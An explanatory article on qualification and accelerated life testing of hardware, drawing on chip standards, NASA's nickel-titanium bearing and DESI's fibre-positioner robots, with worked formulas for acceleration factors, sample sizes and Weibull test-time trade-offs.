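# How long it takes to trust redesigned equipment: qualification testing, accelerated aging and the limits of speeding them up

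## What is qualification testing, and why does it take time?

Qualification is the set of tests and other evidence that a regulator, a customer or the maker's own engineers require before they accept a new or changed part for use. The part may be anything from a memory chip to an aircraft wing. Chip makers work from a common document, *Stress Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits*, from the industry's standards body, JEDEC. It sets baseline tests for new products, families of related products and products whose manufacturing process is changing. After a change to a design, material, process or factory, the maker usually repeats only some of the tests, which engineers call requalification. *Introduction to Qualification Plan* (Shauly, 2025), a lecture from the chip manufacturer Tower Semiconductor, gives an example. A factory that goes from ten layers of metal wiring to twelve, adding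 layers of a type it already makes, need not test the new layers for electromigration (the slow drift of metal atoms under an electric current), but it must check for side effects such as a bowed wafer.

Most of these tests check how a part ages. A part that works when it leaves the factory may fail in its fifth year, and the maker wants to know whether it will before selling any. Qualification therefore takes time even when everyone involved works quickly.

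### A new bearing for the space station

The International Space Station recovers water from urine in a rotating still, whose drum turns on two ball bearings with 50-millimetre bores. The bearings had repeated problems, and in 2011 NASA began to assess replacements made of a nickel-titanium alloy, according to NASA's *NiTi-Hf Alloy for Corrosion Immune, Shockproof Bearings*. Christopher DellaCorte of NASA's Glenn Research Center explained in *Corrosion-proof nickel titanium bearings*, a February 2014 article from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, that the usual materials were unsuitable because the acid in the still corrodes 400C stainless steel and cobalt alloys are too soft.

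The new bearing material, 60NiTi, is less stiff than steel and differs in its residual stresses and in how readily it cracks under tension. DellaCorte treated these differences as reasons to rethink both the bearing's design and its manufacture. Full bearings are expensive and take a long time to test, so Della Corte, Stanford and Jett (2015) describe a quicker test for new bearing materials, in which three balls roll against a rod to cause fatigue. By early 2014 the programme had made bearings in two sizes, with 60NiTi rings and balls of silicon nitride, a ceramic.

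During ground tests in 2014, one bearing failed catastrophically and without warning, DellaCorte, Howard and Moore report. A second bearing on the same shaft was undamaged. The investigators blamed an outer ring that fitted too tightly in its housing, combined with the low stiffness of the alloy. They reproduced the failure to confirm this explanation, then ran a new life test with more carefully matched rings, which DellaCorte and colleagues consider a success. In October 2019 ASM International, a society of materials engineers, described the bearings as a working part of the station's water recycling system. That was about eight years after the assessment began, though the alloy was new and the programme did much besides waiting for tests in that time.

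### Four activities that share a vocabulary

People use "life test" for several activities with different purposes, and a good result in one is weak evidence for the others.

Highly accelerated life testing, or HALT, finds weaknesses in a prototype. Engineers raise the temperature and vibration step by step, separately and together, until something breaks, and then they strengthen whatever broke. Despite its name, HALT does not estimate how long the equipment will last. *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council study of how the US military tests its equipment, explains that the tests are short and the stresses are extreme enough to cause failures that would be unlikely in normal use. It adds that HALT usually leaves out humidity because moisture takes a long time to cause damage.

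An accelerated life test estimates how long equipment will last. Engineers run a sample at a higher stress or a higher rate of use than normal, record when units fail, and use a model to convert those times into life in normal use. The mildest version only removes idle hours, for example by running a car tyre around the clock on a test rig. In a degradation test, engineers measure a gradual change in each unit, such as a spring losing stiffness or a crack growing, instead of waiting for it to fail. A failure mechanism is the physical or chemical process that makes a part fail. The National Research Council finds these methods most useful where a single failure mechanism dominates and responds to a single kind of stress, so engineers mostly apply them to components and seldom to whole systems.

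To show that equipment lasts long enough for approval, a maker runs an agreed number of units for an agreed time, and they pass or fail against a target. NASA (2023) describes a plan that tests 45 electronic parts for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. If none fails, the buyer can be 90% confident that less than 5% of the batch is defective. NASA also cautions that the chip industry's version of this test generally runs long enough for approval but does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime a particular use requires. JEDEC likewise warns that projecting a failure rate usually takes a larger sample than qualification does. A part can therefore be approved without anyone having closely estimated its life.

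Burn-in means running every finished unit for a time, often hot or at raised voltage, so that weak units fail before delivery. It is one form of screening, in which a maker checks each unit to remove the bad ones. Qualification uses up a sample to learn about the design and the manufacturing process. NASA screens space electronics first, allowing at most 5% defective units for most missions and 10% for those that can bear more risk, then runs a separate qualification sequence on the same batch. Burn-in is growing harder for the largest chips. A keynote talk at TestConX (2026), an electronics testing conference, put the power draw of a typical high-performance computing chip at about 300 watts in 2020 and 1,000 watts in 2026, and argued that designers now have to plan for burn-in as part of the product's architecture.

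### Early failures, random failures and wear-out

Makers need all four because parts fail for different reasons at different ages. The failure rate at age *t* is the share of surviving units that fail per hour at that age. It equals f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the fraction of units that have failed by time *t* and f(t) is how fast that fraction is growing. Engineers who plot the failure rate against age tend to get a curve shaped like the side view of a bathtub, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. The rate starts high and falls for several weeks to a few months as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays low and roughly level for most of the product's useful life, when failures are more or less random, and climbs as materials wear out. The curve is mainly a guide, because a chip maker seldom has enough short-term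 and long-term failure data to draw a calibrated one for a real product, according to Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*.

Burn-in addresses only the falling part of the curve, and running it too long would use up the life of good units. A demonstration test on many units for a limited time can set an upper limit on the failure rate in the level part. HALT, which comes before production, exposes weak points in design and workmanship, many of which would otherwise cause early failures. Accelerated life tests and degradation tests cover wear-out, which accounts for most of the waiting.

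A worked example from NIST shows why a short test at ordinary stress is a poor guide to wear-out. A company makes fuel pumps whose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for failure times:

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/η)^β]

Here η sets the scale of the lifetimes and β the shape of the curve. The failure rate falls with age when β is below 1, stays constant when β equals 1, and rises when β is above 1. The pumps have β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours, and a typical pump runs 800 hours a year, so about 30% of them fail within five years. If the company had watched new pumps for only 400 hours, it should have seen about 1.1% fail. An engineer who assumed a constant failure rate would then forecast about 11% failures over five years, roughly a third of the true figure.

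Much the same thing happened to real hardware in the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which points 5,000 optical fibres at distant galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. A small robot with two 4-millimetre motors moves each fibre, and each robot has to survive 100,000 moves over a five-year survey. The motor supplier added an extra bearing to meet a very strict tolerance on how true the shaft ran. Leitner, Aguilar and colleagues (2018), in *Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) Fiber Positioner Production*, report that robots with the new motor performed excellently at first, but more than 80% of them failed the accuracy test after 50,000 moves. The extra bearing probably held the shaft so rigidly that small misalignments wore it out. These robots would have passed the 24-hour burn-in of more than 5,000 moves that every DESI robot went through. Longer life tests on a sample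 caught the fault, and the project removed the extra bearing.

Burn-in did reveal other faults. *Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) Fiber Positioner Thermal and Wind Disturbance Test* (2018) reports that, of twelve robots whose shafts sat too far inward, three failed right after assembly and three more after burn-in. In the same tests, a robot worked well until one of its motors stuck after 40,000 moves.

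### Where the months go

Leitner and colleagues report how long each part of a design change took. Life tests took more than three weeks, thermal tests more than two, and developing new procedures more than two. Making or buying new tools and parts took two to three months, and training technicians took one to two weeks. Done one after another, these steps would take four or five months, and the project allowed three to six months for a change to reach the production line. The table groups steps like these by what could shorten them.

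| Stage | What more labour or better planning can shorten | What waits on physics |
|---|---|---|
| Building samples | Nearly all of it: more machine tools, more suppliers, parts in stock | Curing of glue, heat treatment |
| Stress time | Queues for test stands; tests that can run side by side | The hours, cycles or moves themselves |
| Reading out results | Nearly all of it, with automatic measurement | Very little |
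| Failure analysis | Scans, dissection, expert attention | Making the failure happen again |
| The fix | Redesign, new tooling, training | Curing and heat treatment again |
| Retest | Testing several possible fixes at once | The whole stress time again |

Adding people does not shorten stress time, because each unit has to go through its own ageing. At the burn-in pace of roughly 5,000 moves a day, a DESI robot needs about 20 days to make 100,000 moves, which fits the three weeks that the project allowed. That is already far shorter than the five-year survey, and the engineers achieved it just by cutting out the idle time between moves. A second test stand would have let them test more robots in those three weeks, but no single robot would have reached 100,000 moves sooner. Well-made parts also make it harder to estimate life precisely, because the precision depends on how many units fail,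 and good parts hardly ever do. NIST calls this the paradox of reliability analysis.

Measuring units only at intervals can delay the discovery of failures, and engineers learn only that a unit failed sometime between two measurements. The DESI team put its robots through 2,000 to 10,000 random moves at a stretch and then checked their accuracy with a camera on a grid of 192 points, so a failure could go unnoticed for up to 10,000 moves. Continuous monitoring is an inexpensive way to detect failures sooner.

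Failure analysis is mostly skilled work, and better instruments speed it up. When some DESI motors began to fail intermittently, high-resolution X-ray scans showed that the assembly procedure risked squeezing the gearbox, and a minor change to the procedure and tooling removed the risk. Confirming a cause can take longer than finding it, because a fault that takes weeks to appear may take weeks to reproduce. NASA's team had to break another bearing to confirm its diagnosis.

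Retesting adds to the delay because the tests must run one after the other. The National Research Council describes the usual cycle as "test, analyze, fix, and test". The second test checks whether the fix worked, so it cannot start until the first has exposed the fault. At 5,000 moves a day, the DESI motor with the bad bearing needs about 10 days to reach 50,000 moves, and the corrected motor needs about 20 days to reach 100,000. Together the two tests take about a month, even if the diagnosis and the new parts take no time.

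Good planning can avoid some of this. If the project had tested motors with and without the extra bearing side by side from the start, a single run would have been enough, though it would have needed more samples. But planning helps only with faults that someone has thought of. According to *The Robotic Multi-Object Focal Plane System of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument* (2022), life tests of at least 100,000 moves on 78 robots did not reveal a significant class of motor failures, which the team discovered only after installing the robots on the telescope.

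### The time floor

The time floor is the shortest time the work can take, however many people, machines and test units the maker adds. For a DESI redesign that worked the first time, it would be about three weeks. The change actually took three to six months, so money and organisation could have removed most of the delay. For an electronic part that must pass the 1,000-hour test, the floor is about six weeks, and each failure that forces a retest adds to it.

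The minimum testing time, or time floor, depends on the part and the standard of proof. It falls if engineers find a harsher test that still produces the same failures as normal use, or if the buyer agrees to accept less evidence, and it rises with the lifespan the maker has to promise. Some forecasts of very fast industrial growth involve machines that build more machines, so that the supply of labour and equipment multiplies with every round. This multiplication does not shorten the time floor, so if the machines need frequent redesign, testing could limit how fast such an economy improves.

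## How does an accelerated test turn years of use into weeks?

An accelerated life test raises either the rate of use or a stress such as temperature or voltage. Engineers need the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. With a factor of 50, a unit that survives 1,000 hours of testing should survive 50,000 hours in service.

### Using equipment more often

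A washing machine stands idle for most of the week. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe an agitator bearing with a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week, meaning that half of the bearings fail within that time. At 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, the median life falls to about 10 months, because it is still about 5,000 loads. Engineers can also stop the test before half of the bearings fail, so they may learn something useful within weeks.

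The acceleration factor for such a test is the test rate divided by the normal rate, which is 14 for the bearing. This holds only if the speed of testing does not change how many cycles a part survives, a condition that statisticians call reciprocity. Electrical insulation roughly meets it. In one experiment, raising the frequency of an alternating voltage from 60 to 412 hertz shortened the insulation's life by about the same ratio, 6.9. A toaster does not meet it unless it has time to cool between cycles. Some copier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test makes them look better than they are. Engineers who suspect such an effect test at two or more speeds and fit a power *p*:

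AF = (test rate / normal rate)^p

Reciprocity means *p* = 1, and the copier parts have a *p* below 1. The same reasoning applies to paint and plastics that sunlight degrades. Some outdoor test sites use mirrors to concentrate sunlight to five times its normal strength, which does five times the damage only if *p* = 1.

Laboratories use this method to study metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, usually loading specimens 10 to 50 times a second. At 50 cycles a second, Escobar and Meeker calculate, a specimen reaches a million cycles in about five hours, ten million in two days and 100 million in about 20 days. Engineers can load specimens faster, but this can warm the metal and change how quickly it cracks.

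Testing at a higher rate mostly helps with equipment that often sits idle in normal use. A pump or server that already runs day and night has no idle hours to remove, so unless it can run faster than normal without changing how it fails, engineers have to raise the stress instead.

### Raising the temperature

Heat speeds up many of the chemical reactions that age a part. In the late 1800s the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by experiment that the rate *R* of a simple reaction depends on temperature like this:

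R = γ exp(−Ea / kT)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and γ is a constant of the material. *Ea* is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), which in a simple reaction is the minimum energy the reaction needs. In a life test, it measures how strongly a failure mechanism speeds up with temperature.

Suppose that a part fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage, *D*. The time to failure is then D/R. Dividing the time to failure in normal use by the time to failure in the test gives the acceleration factor:

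AF = (D / R_use) / (D / R_test) = R_test / R_use = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Because *D* and γ cancel out, engineers need to know only the two temperatures and the activation energy, not how much damage makes the part fail or how fast the reaction runs.

Chip makers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a use temperature of 55 °C (328.15 K) and a test temperature of 125 °C (398.15 K). The difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is 0.000536, and 0.7 divided by *k* is about 8,123. Their product is 4.35, and exp(4.35) is about 78. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents about 78,000 hours, or 8.9 years, of continuous use. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses a factor of 77 for the same case and treats 1,000 hours as ten years of use, which slightly overstates the equivalent time.

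The acceleration factor depends as much on the part's temperature in use as on the oven's temperature. Monolithic Power Systems' *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* gives the example of a chip that spends 12,000 hours at 87 °C. Simulating that takes 1,393 hours at 125 °C, a factor of only 8.6. For a chip that will work at 55 °C, each hour in the same oven simulates nine times as many hours of use.

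Most real failures involve several chemical steps, and the formula works if one slow step controls the pace. If two reactions with different activation energies both damage the part, no single factor converts test time into service time. Blish and Durrant (2000), in *Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models*, a review for the chip industry consortium SEMATECH, add that the failures must come from a single population, that failure times must have the same spread in the test and in service, and that engineers must compare test and service at the same percentage of failures. Under these conditions, a factor of 78 applies to both the first failures and the median failure.

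Some failures happen faster in the cold. Fast electrons inside a transistor can damage its thin insulating layer, and Blish and Durrant put the activation energy for this at −0.1 to −0.2 eV. At −0.15 eV, an hour in a 125 °C oven would do only as much of this damage as 24 minutes at 55 °C, so engineers test for it by cooling the transistor. In one worked example, they cool it to −40 °C, which multiplies the rate of damage by 8, and drive it hard enough to raise a stray current in the silicon tenfold, which multiplies the rate by another 1,000.

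### Temperature swings, voltage, humidity and current

Other stresses have their own formulas. Most use the ratio of test stress to normal stress, raised to a power that engineers estimate from experiments. The table gives the usual forms, with typical values from Blish and Durrant and, for voltage, from Escobar and Meeker.

| Stress and formula | Acceleration factor | Typical values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
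| Temperature swing, ΔT (Coffin-Manson) | (ΔT_test / ΔT_use)^q | q = 1–3 for solder and other ductile metals, 3–5 for hard alloys, 6–9 for brittle materials | 80 °C swings instead of 20 °C, q = 4: 256 per cycle |
| Voltage, V (inverse power law) | (V_test / V_use)^n | n ≈ 9 for one generator insulation | 170 volts per mm instead of 120: 23 |
| Relative humidity, RH (Peck) | (RH_test / RH_use)^2.7 × temperature factor | Ea = 0.7–0.8 eV for corroding aluminium | 85% instead of 10%: 323 before heating |
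| Current density in metal lines, J (Black) | (J_test / J_use)^N × temperature factor | N = 1–2, Ea = 0.5–0.9 eV for aluminium and its alloys | Ten times the current, N = 2: 100 before heating |

Temperature swings crack parts because different materials expand by different amounts. The number of normal cycles that one test cycle counts for is the ratio of the test swing to the service swing, raised to an exponent *q*. If the test swings are five times as wide, each cycle counts for 25 normal ones when *q* is 2 and for about 78,000 when *q* is 7. Solder also creeps, or slowly deforms under load, at ordinary operating temperatures, so the time it spends hot matters as well as the number of cycles. Heating and cooling take time too, and a chamber that manages two cycles an hour needs about three weeks for 1,000 cycles.

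The voltage formula has less theory behind it than the temperature formula, and engineers use it mainly because it has fitted past data well. Mild tests can also be slow. In the generator example, engineers tested 75 samples of a new insulation, meant for 120 volts per millimetre, at five levels from 170 to 220. After 6,480 hours, or about nine months, 39 samples had not failed, including all 15 at the lowest level. The best estimate of the exponent was 9, which gives an acceleration factor of 23 at 170 volts per millimetre. If the true exponent is 7, the factor is 11, and if it is 11, the factor is 46.

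Voltage can have a steeper effect in chips. For one family of products, Microchip's *Definition of Terms* gives an acceleration factor of 2.72 for every 0.1 volts around a supply of 1.15 volts. Microchip's *Industrial Device Mission Profile Example* gives a factor of 77.7 for raising the temperature from 55 °C to 125 °C. If the two effects multiply, chips in an oven at 125 °C with an extra 0.1 volts would age about 211 times as fast. Combining stresses lets engineers shorten a test without raising any one stress as far.

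Black's formula describes electromigration. The figures in the table are for aluminium wiring, which copper has since replaced in most advanced chips. The strong currents in a test also heat the wire. An engineer who overlooks this heating will attribute all of the damage to the current and estimate too large an exponent for current. If the true exponent is 2 and the estimate is 3, projecting life at a tenth of the test current would overestimate it tenfold.

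### The four-day humidity test

Moisture that gets through a chip's plastic casing can corrode the metal inside. The older test for this runs chips for 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% relative humidity. Under JEDEC's *Highly-Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, a maker can run them for 96 hours at 130 °C and the same humidity in a pressure chamber. JEDEC treats this as equal to at least 1,000 hours of the older test, a speedup of about ten times. The Arrhenius formula gives a speedup of 13 to 18 times between these temperatures, using the activation energies of 0.7 to 0.8 eV usual for aluminium corrosion, so JEDEC's figure is fairly cautious.

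The equivalence applies only if the chip's casing absorbs as much moisture as it will hold within 24 hours. Moisture has to seep through the plastic before it can corrode anything, and a thick casing may take longer than 24 hours to fill. If it does, JEDEC requires a longer test. Seepage and corrosion are separate processes, so a higher temperature may speed up one more than the other.

The heat of a working chip also dries it out. A chip in a machine that never stops may therefore corrode more slowly than one in a machine that often stands idle, and a test that leaves the power on could miss the corrosion. If the chip runs more than 10 °C hotter than the chamber, JEDEC advises switching the power off and on, so that moisture can collect while the chip is cool. For casings at least 2 mm thick, one on-off cycle should take no more than two hours.

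The basic test conditions are still in use. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Semiconductor devices* (2025) covers an unpowered version of the test and includes both the 96 hours at 130 °C and a milder option of 264 hours at 110 °C.

Projecting from this test to an office is much riskier than comparing two humid chambers. Blish and Durrant calculate a factor of about 81,000 between a 130 °C humidity chamber and a computer with 10% humidity inside and a chip temperature of 50 °C. At that rate, 96 hours in the chamber would represent almost 900 years on a desk. But they also report that the industry lacked data below 85% humidity and that the choice among four competing formulas was largely personal preference. For the change in humidity alone, Peck's formula gives a factor of 323, while another of the four, an exponential, gives from about 1,800 to 77,000 within its usual range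 of constants. The 96-hour test shows only that a chip resists moisture about as well as chips that pass the older test.

### The shortest possible test

Once engineers know the life they have to show and the highest safe factor, they can work out the time floor for a single round of testing:

shortest test = required life / largest factor that leaves the failure mechanism unchanged

With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip in a 125 °C oven ages about 77.7 times as fast as one in service at 55 °C. Ten years of continuous use is 87,600 hours, so the test takes at least 87,600 / 77.7, or about 1,130 hours (47 days). Each chip has to spend the full 47 days in an oven, so adding ovens does not shorten the test, however many chips have to survive.

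A hotter oven shortens the test. At 150 °C the acceleration factor is about 259, so ten years of use takes 14 days to simulate. According to Texas Instruments, most modern chips go through 300 hours at 150 °C, which at an activation energy of 0.7 eV ages them as much as 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Finishing in a week would require a factor of 521, which the Arrhenius formula gives at about 166 °C.

| Temperature in service | Test at 125 °C | Test at 150 °C | Test at 166 °C |
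|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 47 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| 87 °C | 14 months | 4 months | 2 months |

These figures are for ten years of continuous use at 0.7 eV. If the equipment runs only eight hours a day, ten years of service contains a third as many operating hours, and the 47-day test shrinks to 16 days. Engineers can shorten the test this way only for damage that stops when the power is off, and corrosion does not.

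A part can usually fail in more than one way, and each way has its own minimum test time. Engineers can run these tests at the same time on different samples, so testing takes at least as long as the longest one. That is often the test for the mechanism that responds least to heat. With an activation energy of 0.3 eV, 1,000 hours at 125 °C represents only about nine months at 55 °C, and simulating ten years would take a year and a half. Engineers would look for another stress, such as voltage, to speed up that mechanism.

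### Why not use a hotter oven?

The formulas set no upper limit on how much a test can be accelerated. In an example for the thin insulating oxide in a transistor, Blish and Durrant raise the temperature from 50 °C to 300 °C and double the electric field. This gives an acceleration factor of about 20 billion, so about 0.015 seconds of testing would represent ten years of use. Engineers can test a small structure on bare silicon under conditions like these, but a finished chip in its casing would not survive them.

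At 166 °C several things in a finished chip are already changing. The plastic around the chip has a glass transition temperature, above which it turns from hard and glassy to soft and rubbery and expands much more with each degree. For many of these plastics, this temperature is within a few tens of degrees of 166 °C. Moisture lowers it, and JEDEC cautions that a humid test above the transition temperature may cause failures unrelated to those in the older test. Traditional tin-lead solder melts at 183 °C and creeps readily well below that. A running chip also heats itself. In an example in Renesas' *Calculation semiconductor failure rates*, the inside of a part is 20 °C hotter than the oven, so a 150 °C oven would put the chip at 170 °C.

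Some damage slows down if the oven is too hot. Manufacture can leave the aluminium wires in a chip under mechanical stress, which gradually pulls atoms away and opens gaps in the metal. Heat makes the atoms more mobile but also relaxes the stress. The damage is fastest at some temperature between about 150 °C and 250 °C, and heating the wires beyond it lengthens the test. In 2000 chip makers typically baked test wires in this range for 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or six to twelve weeks.

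Engineers find how far they can accelerate a test by running it at several levels of stress and examining what broke. When the stress is heat and a single mechanism causes the failures, plotting the logarithm of the failure rate against 1/T, where T is absolute temperature, should give a straight line. A point off the line suggests that a different mechanism has begun. Escobar and Meeker describe a plastic insulation for electromagnets, meant to work at 50 kilovolts per millimetre, that engineers tested at five levels from 100 to 361. Results at the lowest four levels fell close to a line, but at the highest the insulation failed in a new way, probably because it overheated. In a test of light-emitting diodes, a new kind of failure appeared at the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps. Including those results in the calculation gave physically impossible lifetimes for normal use. In both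 cases the analysts left out the results from the harshest setting.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust large acceleration factors. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans, who wrote in 1991 that factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination". At a factor of 10, showing ten years of life would take a year. Chip makers use much larger factors, such as 78 or 259, with some justification, because they have tested similar materials and failure mechanisms for decades. A maker of something new has no such record and would be wiser to start from Evans's figure. Even a straight line on the graph is limited evidence, because it covers only the test temperatures, and the test may miss a mechanism that matters only at the lower temperature of use.

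### What if the activation energy is wrong?

Engineers seldom know the activation energy exactly, and a small error has a large effect because the formula is exponential. Escobar and Meeker give the example of an electrical power component with an adhesive bond that works at 50 °C and is to be tested at 120 °C. Experience with the product suggested an activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Escobar and Meeker's factors.

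| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours of test stands for | Shortest test for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12.9 | 1.5 years | 283 days |
| 0.5 eV | 24.5 | 2.8 years | 149 days |
| 0.6 eV | 46.4 | 5.3 years | 79 days |

A careful maker would assume an activation energy of 0.4 eV and test for 283 days. If the true value is 0.6 eV, about 200 of those days were needed only because the maker didn't know it.

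The maker can measure the activation energy by testing units in two ovens and comparing how long they last:

Ea = k × ln(t₁/t₂) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the lifetimes at temperatures T₁ and T₂. With ovens at 100 °C and 120 °C, a 20% error in the ratio of the two lifetimes shifts the calculated activation energy by about 0.12 eV, more than the gap between rows in the table. With ovens at 80 °C and 120 °C, the same error shifts it by only about 0.05 eV, but if the activation energy is 0.5 eV, the units at 80 °C take about five times as long to fail as those at 120 °C.

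At low temperatures, units may not fail at all during a test. In one experiment on an electronic device that normally works at 10 °C, none of the 30 units tested at that temperature failed, while 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C, and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Nearly all of the information came from the hotter tests, so the engineers had to extrapolate from those results to 10 °C.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the constants in it. In a test of springs, Escobar and Meeker estimated the number of cycles by which 10% would fail. The estimate fell from 900 million to 84 million when they changed the assumed relationship between the spring's movement and its life. The data fit the higher estimate better but did not rule out the lower one, so they suggest that a cautious designer use the lower.

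Engineers can reuse an activation energy once they have measured it. JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016) lists values for the common ways chips fail. Makers of jet-engine alloys similarly use past data to project years of creep from shorter, hotter tests. A redesign that keeps the same materials and stresses can therefore often go straight to the short, hot test. If the redesign uses a new adhesive, its maker first has to run units in cooler ovens and wait for them to fail.

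## Can testing more units replace testing for longer?

A maker in a hurry might test 2,300 chips for 100 hours instead of 230 chips for 1,000 hours. Both plans total 230,000 chip-hours, and they provide equally good evidence if the chips fail at random. But if the chips wear out, the shorter test provides much weaker evidence, and may provide none.

### How many units have to survive?

In a zero-failure test, engineers run a sample for the required life, or its accelerated equivalent, and accept the design only if every unit survives. Suppose that a share R of all units would survive such a test. If the units fail independently of each other, the chance that n of them all survive is Rⁿ. With R at 99%, 230 units would all survive only 9.9% of the time. When all 230 do survive, engineers say they have shown 99% reliability with 90% confidence. For any confidence C, they need Rⁿ to be at most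 1 − C, which gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

At 90% confidence, this comes to 22 units for 90% reliability, 45 for 95% and 230 for 99%, as ASTM's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* (2021) sets out. The 45 matches the NASA plan for electronic parts. Each extra nine takes about ten times as many units, so 99.9% takes 2,302. A common chip standard requires 231 units, and if none of them fails, the maker can be 90% confident that at most 0.99% of its chips (1 − 0.1^(1/231)) would fail the same test.

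The formula does not depend on how many units the maker will eventually sell, but it applies only if the sample is typical of them. If all 231 chips were made in one good week, testing another thousand from that week would not reveal problems in chips made in a worse week.

None of these sample sizes shortens the test. Makers of artificial heart valves usually show the fatigue life of valve components with pass-or-fail tests, according to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023). In a zero-failure test, every component has to run the full duration without a fracture. A heart that beats 70 times a minute flexes a valve about 37 million times a year. A machine that flexes valves 50 times a second would take 85 days to run through ten years of beats, whether the maker tested 29 components or 2,900.

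A larger sample can still save time indirectly by letting the test allow a failure, since zero-failure tests reject many good designs. Suppose a chip design has a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target. A test of 230 such chips would still have at least one failure about a fifth of the time, and the maker might then have to investigate and start again. A test that allows one failure needs 388 chips to give the same confidence that the design meets the target, but this design would fail it only about 6% of the time. If the test runs for 1,000 hours, the extra 158 chips make a six-week delay much less likely.

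### From survivors to a failure rate

Chip buyers often want a failure rate, which engineers quote in FIT, or failures per billion device-hours. If the failure rate λ is constant, a unit survives t hours with probability exp(−λt), and n units all survive with probability exp(−λnt). Setting this equal to 1 − C gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with a test without failures:

λ = −ln(1 − C) / (n × t × AF)

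Testing 231 chips for 1,000 hours in an oven at 125 °C, with an acceleration factor (AF) of 78, is equivalent to about 18 million chip-hours of normal use. The upper limit on the failure rate is 2.303 / 18,018,000 per hour, or 128 FIT, at 90% confidence and 51 FIT at 60% confidence. The same test gives both figures, so a buyer comparing two suppliers has to check which confidence level each one used.

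These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. In a data centre with 10,000 of these chips running day and night, 128 FIT would mean about 11 failures a year. If one of the 231 chips had failed in the test, the limit at 90% confidence would have risen to 216 FIT, by the chi-squared method that ReliaSoft's *Reliability Test Design* describes for constant failure rates.

The formula contains only the product of n and t, so doubling the number of units halves the test time. To show a rate below 10 FIT at 90% confidence, a maker could test 231 chips for about 17 months or spend more on chips and ovens and test 2,950 chips for six weeks.

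Testing more chips does not make the acceleration factor more certain, because an error in the factor affects every chip equally and does not average out. If the activation energy is 0.6 eV instead of 0.7, the factor falls from 78 to about 42 and the limit of 128 FIT rises to about 240.

### When parts wear out

Test hours on different units are interchangeable only if a part that has run for 900 hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Random failures roughly meet this condition, but failures from fatigue, corrosion and wear do not.

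The Weibull formula gives the price of a shorter test. Under it, a unit survives to time t with probability exp[−(t/η)^β]. If a share R must survive to the required life L, then (L/η)^β = −ln R. The chance that n units all survive a test of length t is therefore:

exp[−n(t/η)^β] = R^(n(t/L)^β)

Requiring this to be at most 1 − C gives the rule for trading units against time:

n × (t/L)^β ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

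When the test lasts for the full life, t/L is 1 and the rule reduces to the earlier formula for any β. The table shows how many units must survive tests of other lengths to demonstrate 99% reliability with 90% confidence. It uses ASTM's typical values of β, which are 1.5 to 2 for bearings that fail by flaking and 4.5 to 6 for aerospace parts that fail by fatigue after very many load cycles.

| Shape, β | Twice the required life | Full life | Half the life | A tenth of the life |
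|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random failures) | 115 | 230 | 459 | 2,292 |
| 2 (some bearings) | 58 | 230 | 917 | 22,911 |
| 3 | 29 | 230 | 1,833 | 229,106 |
| 5 (fatigue in aerospace parts) | 8 | 230 | 7,332 | 22.9 million |

Cutting the test time by a factor of ten requires 10^β times as many units, or 1,000 times as many when β is 3. Testing ten times as many units shortens the test only to 46% of its original length when β is 3, and to 63% when β is 5. A larger sample allows a shorter test because it contains more units that fail unusually early. When β is 3, the first failure among 1,000 units tends to come at about a tenth of the age at which a single unit typically fails. When β is 5, it comes at about a quarter of that age.

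Testing for longer can also replace testing more units, which is useful when the equipment is expensive. A maker that can afford only eight samples of a part with a β of 5 can run them for twice the required life.

Many engineers assume a constant failure rate anyway because the arithmetic is easy, though ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis* (2024) calls that assumption "rarely appropriate". ASTM calls it common practice and conservative, since it requires more testing than a wear-out model would. But it is conservative only when the test runs longer than the required life. In one of ASTM's examples, a test lasts half the required life, allows one failure and has to show that 90% of units would survive the full life. It needs 75 units if β is 1 (a constant failure rate), 296 if β is 3 and 1,182 if β is 5.

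Choosing β is therefore the weak point of any short test, and a test without failures gives no information about it. Suppose a maker assumes a β of 2 and runs 917 units for half the required life without a failure. If β is really 5, the maker has shown 99% reliability with only 25% confidence, not 90%. Makers can run some units until they break, as *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* recommends, but a good part will take longer than the required life to break. They can also borrow β from similar parts, though a value measured in a hot oven may not apply in service. The model in *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (Konar, Jat and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by letting temperature and voltage change β as well as the timescale.

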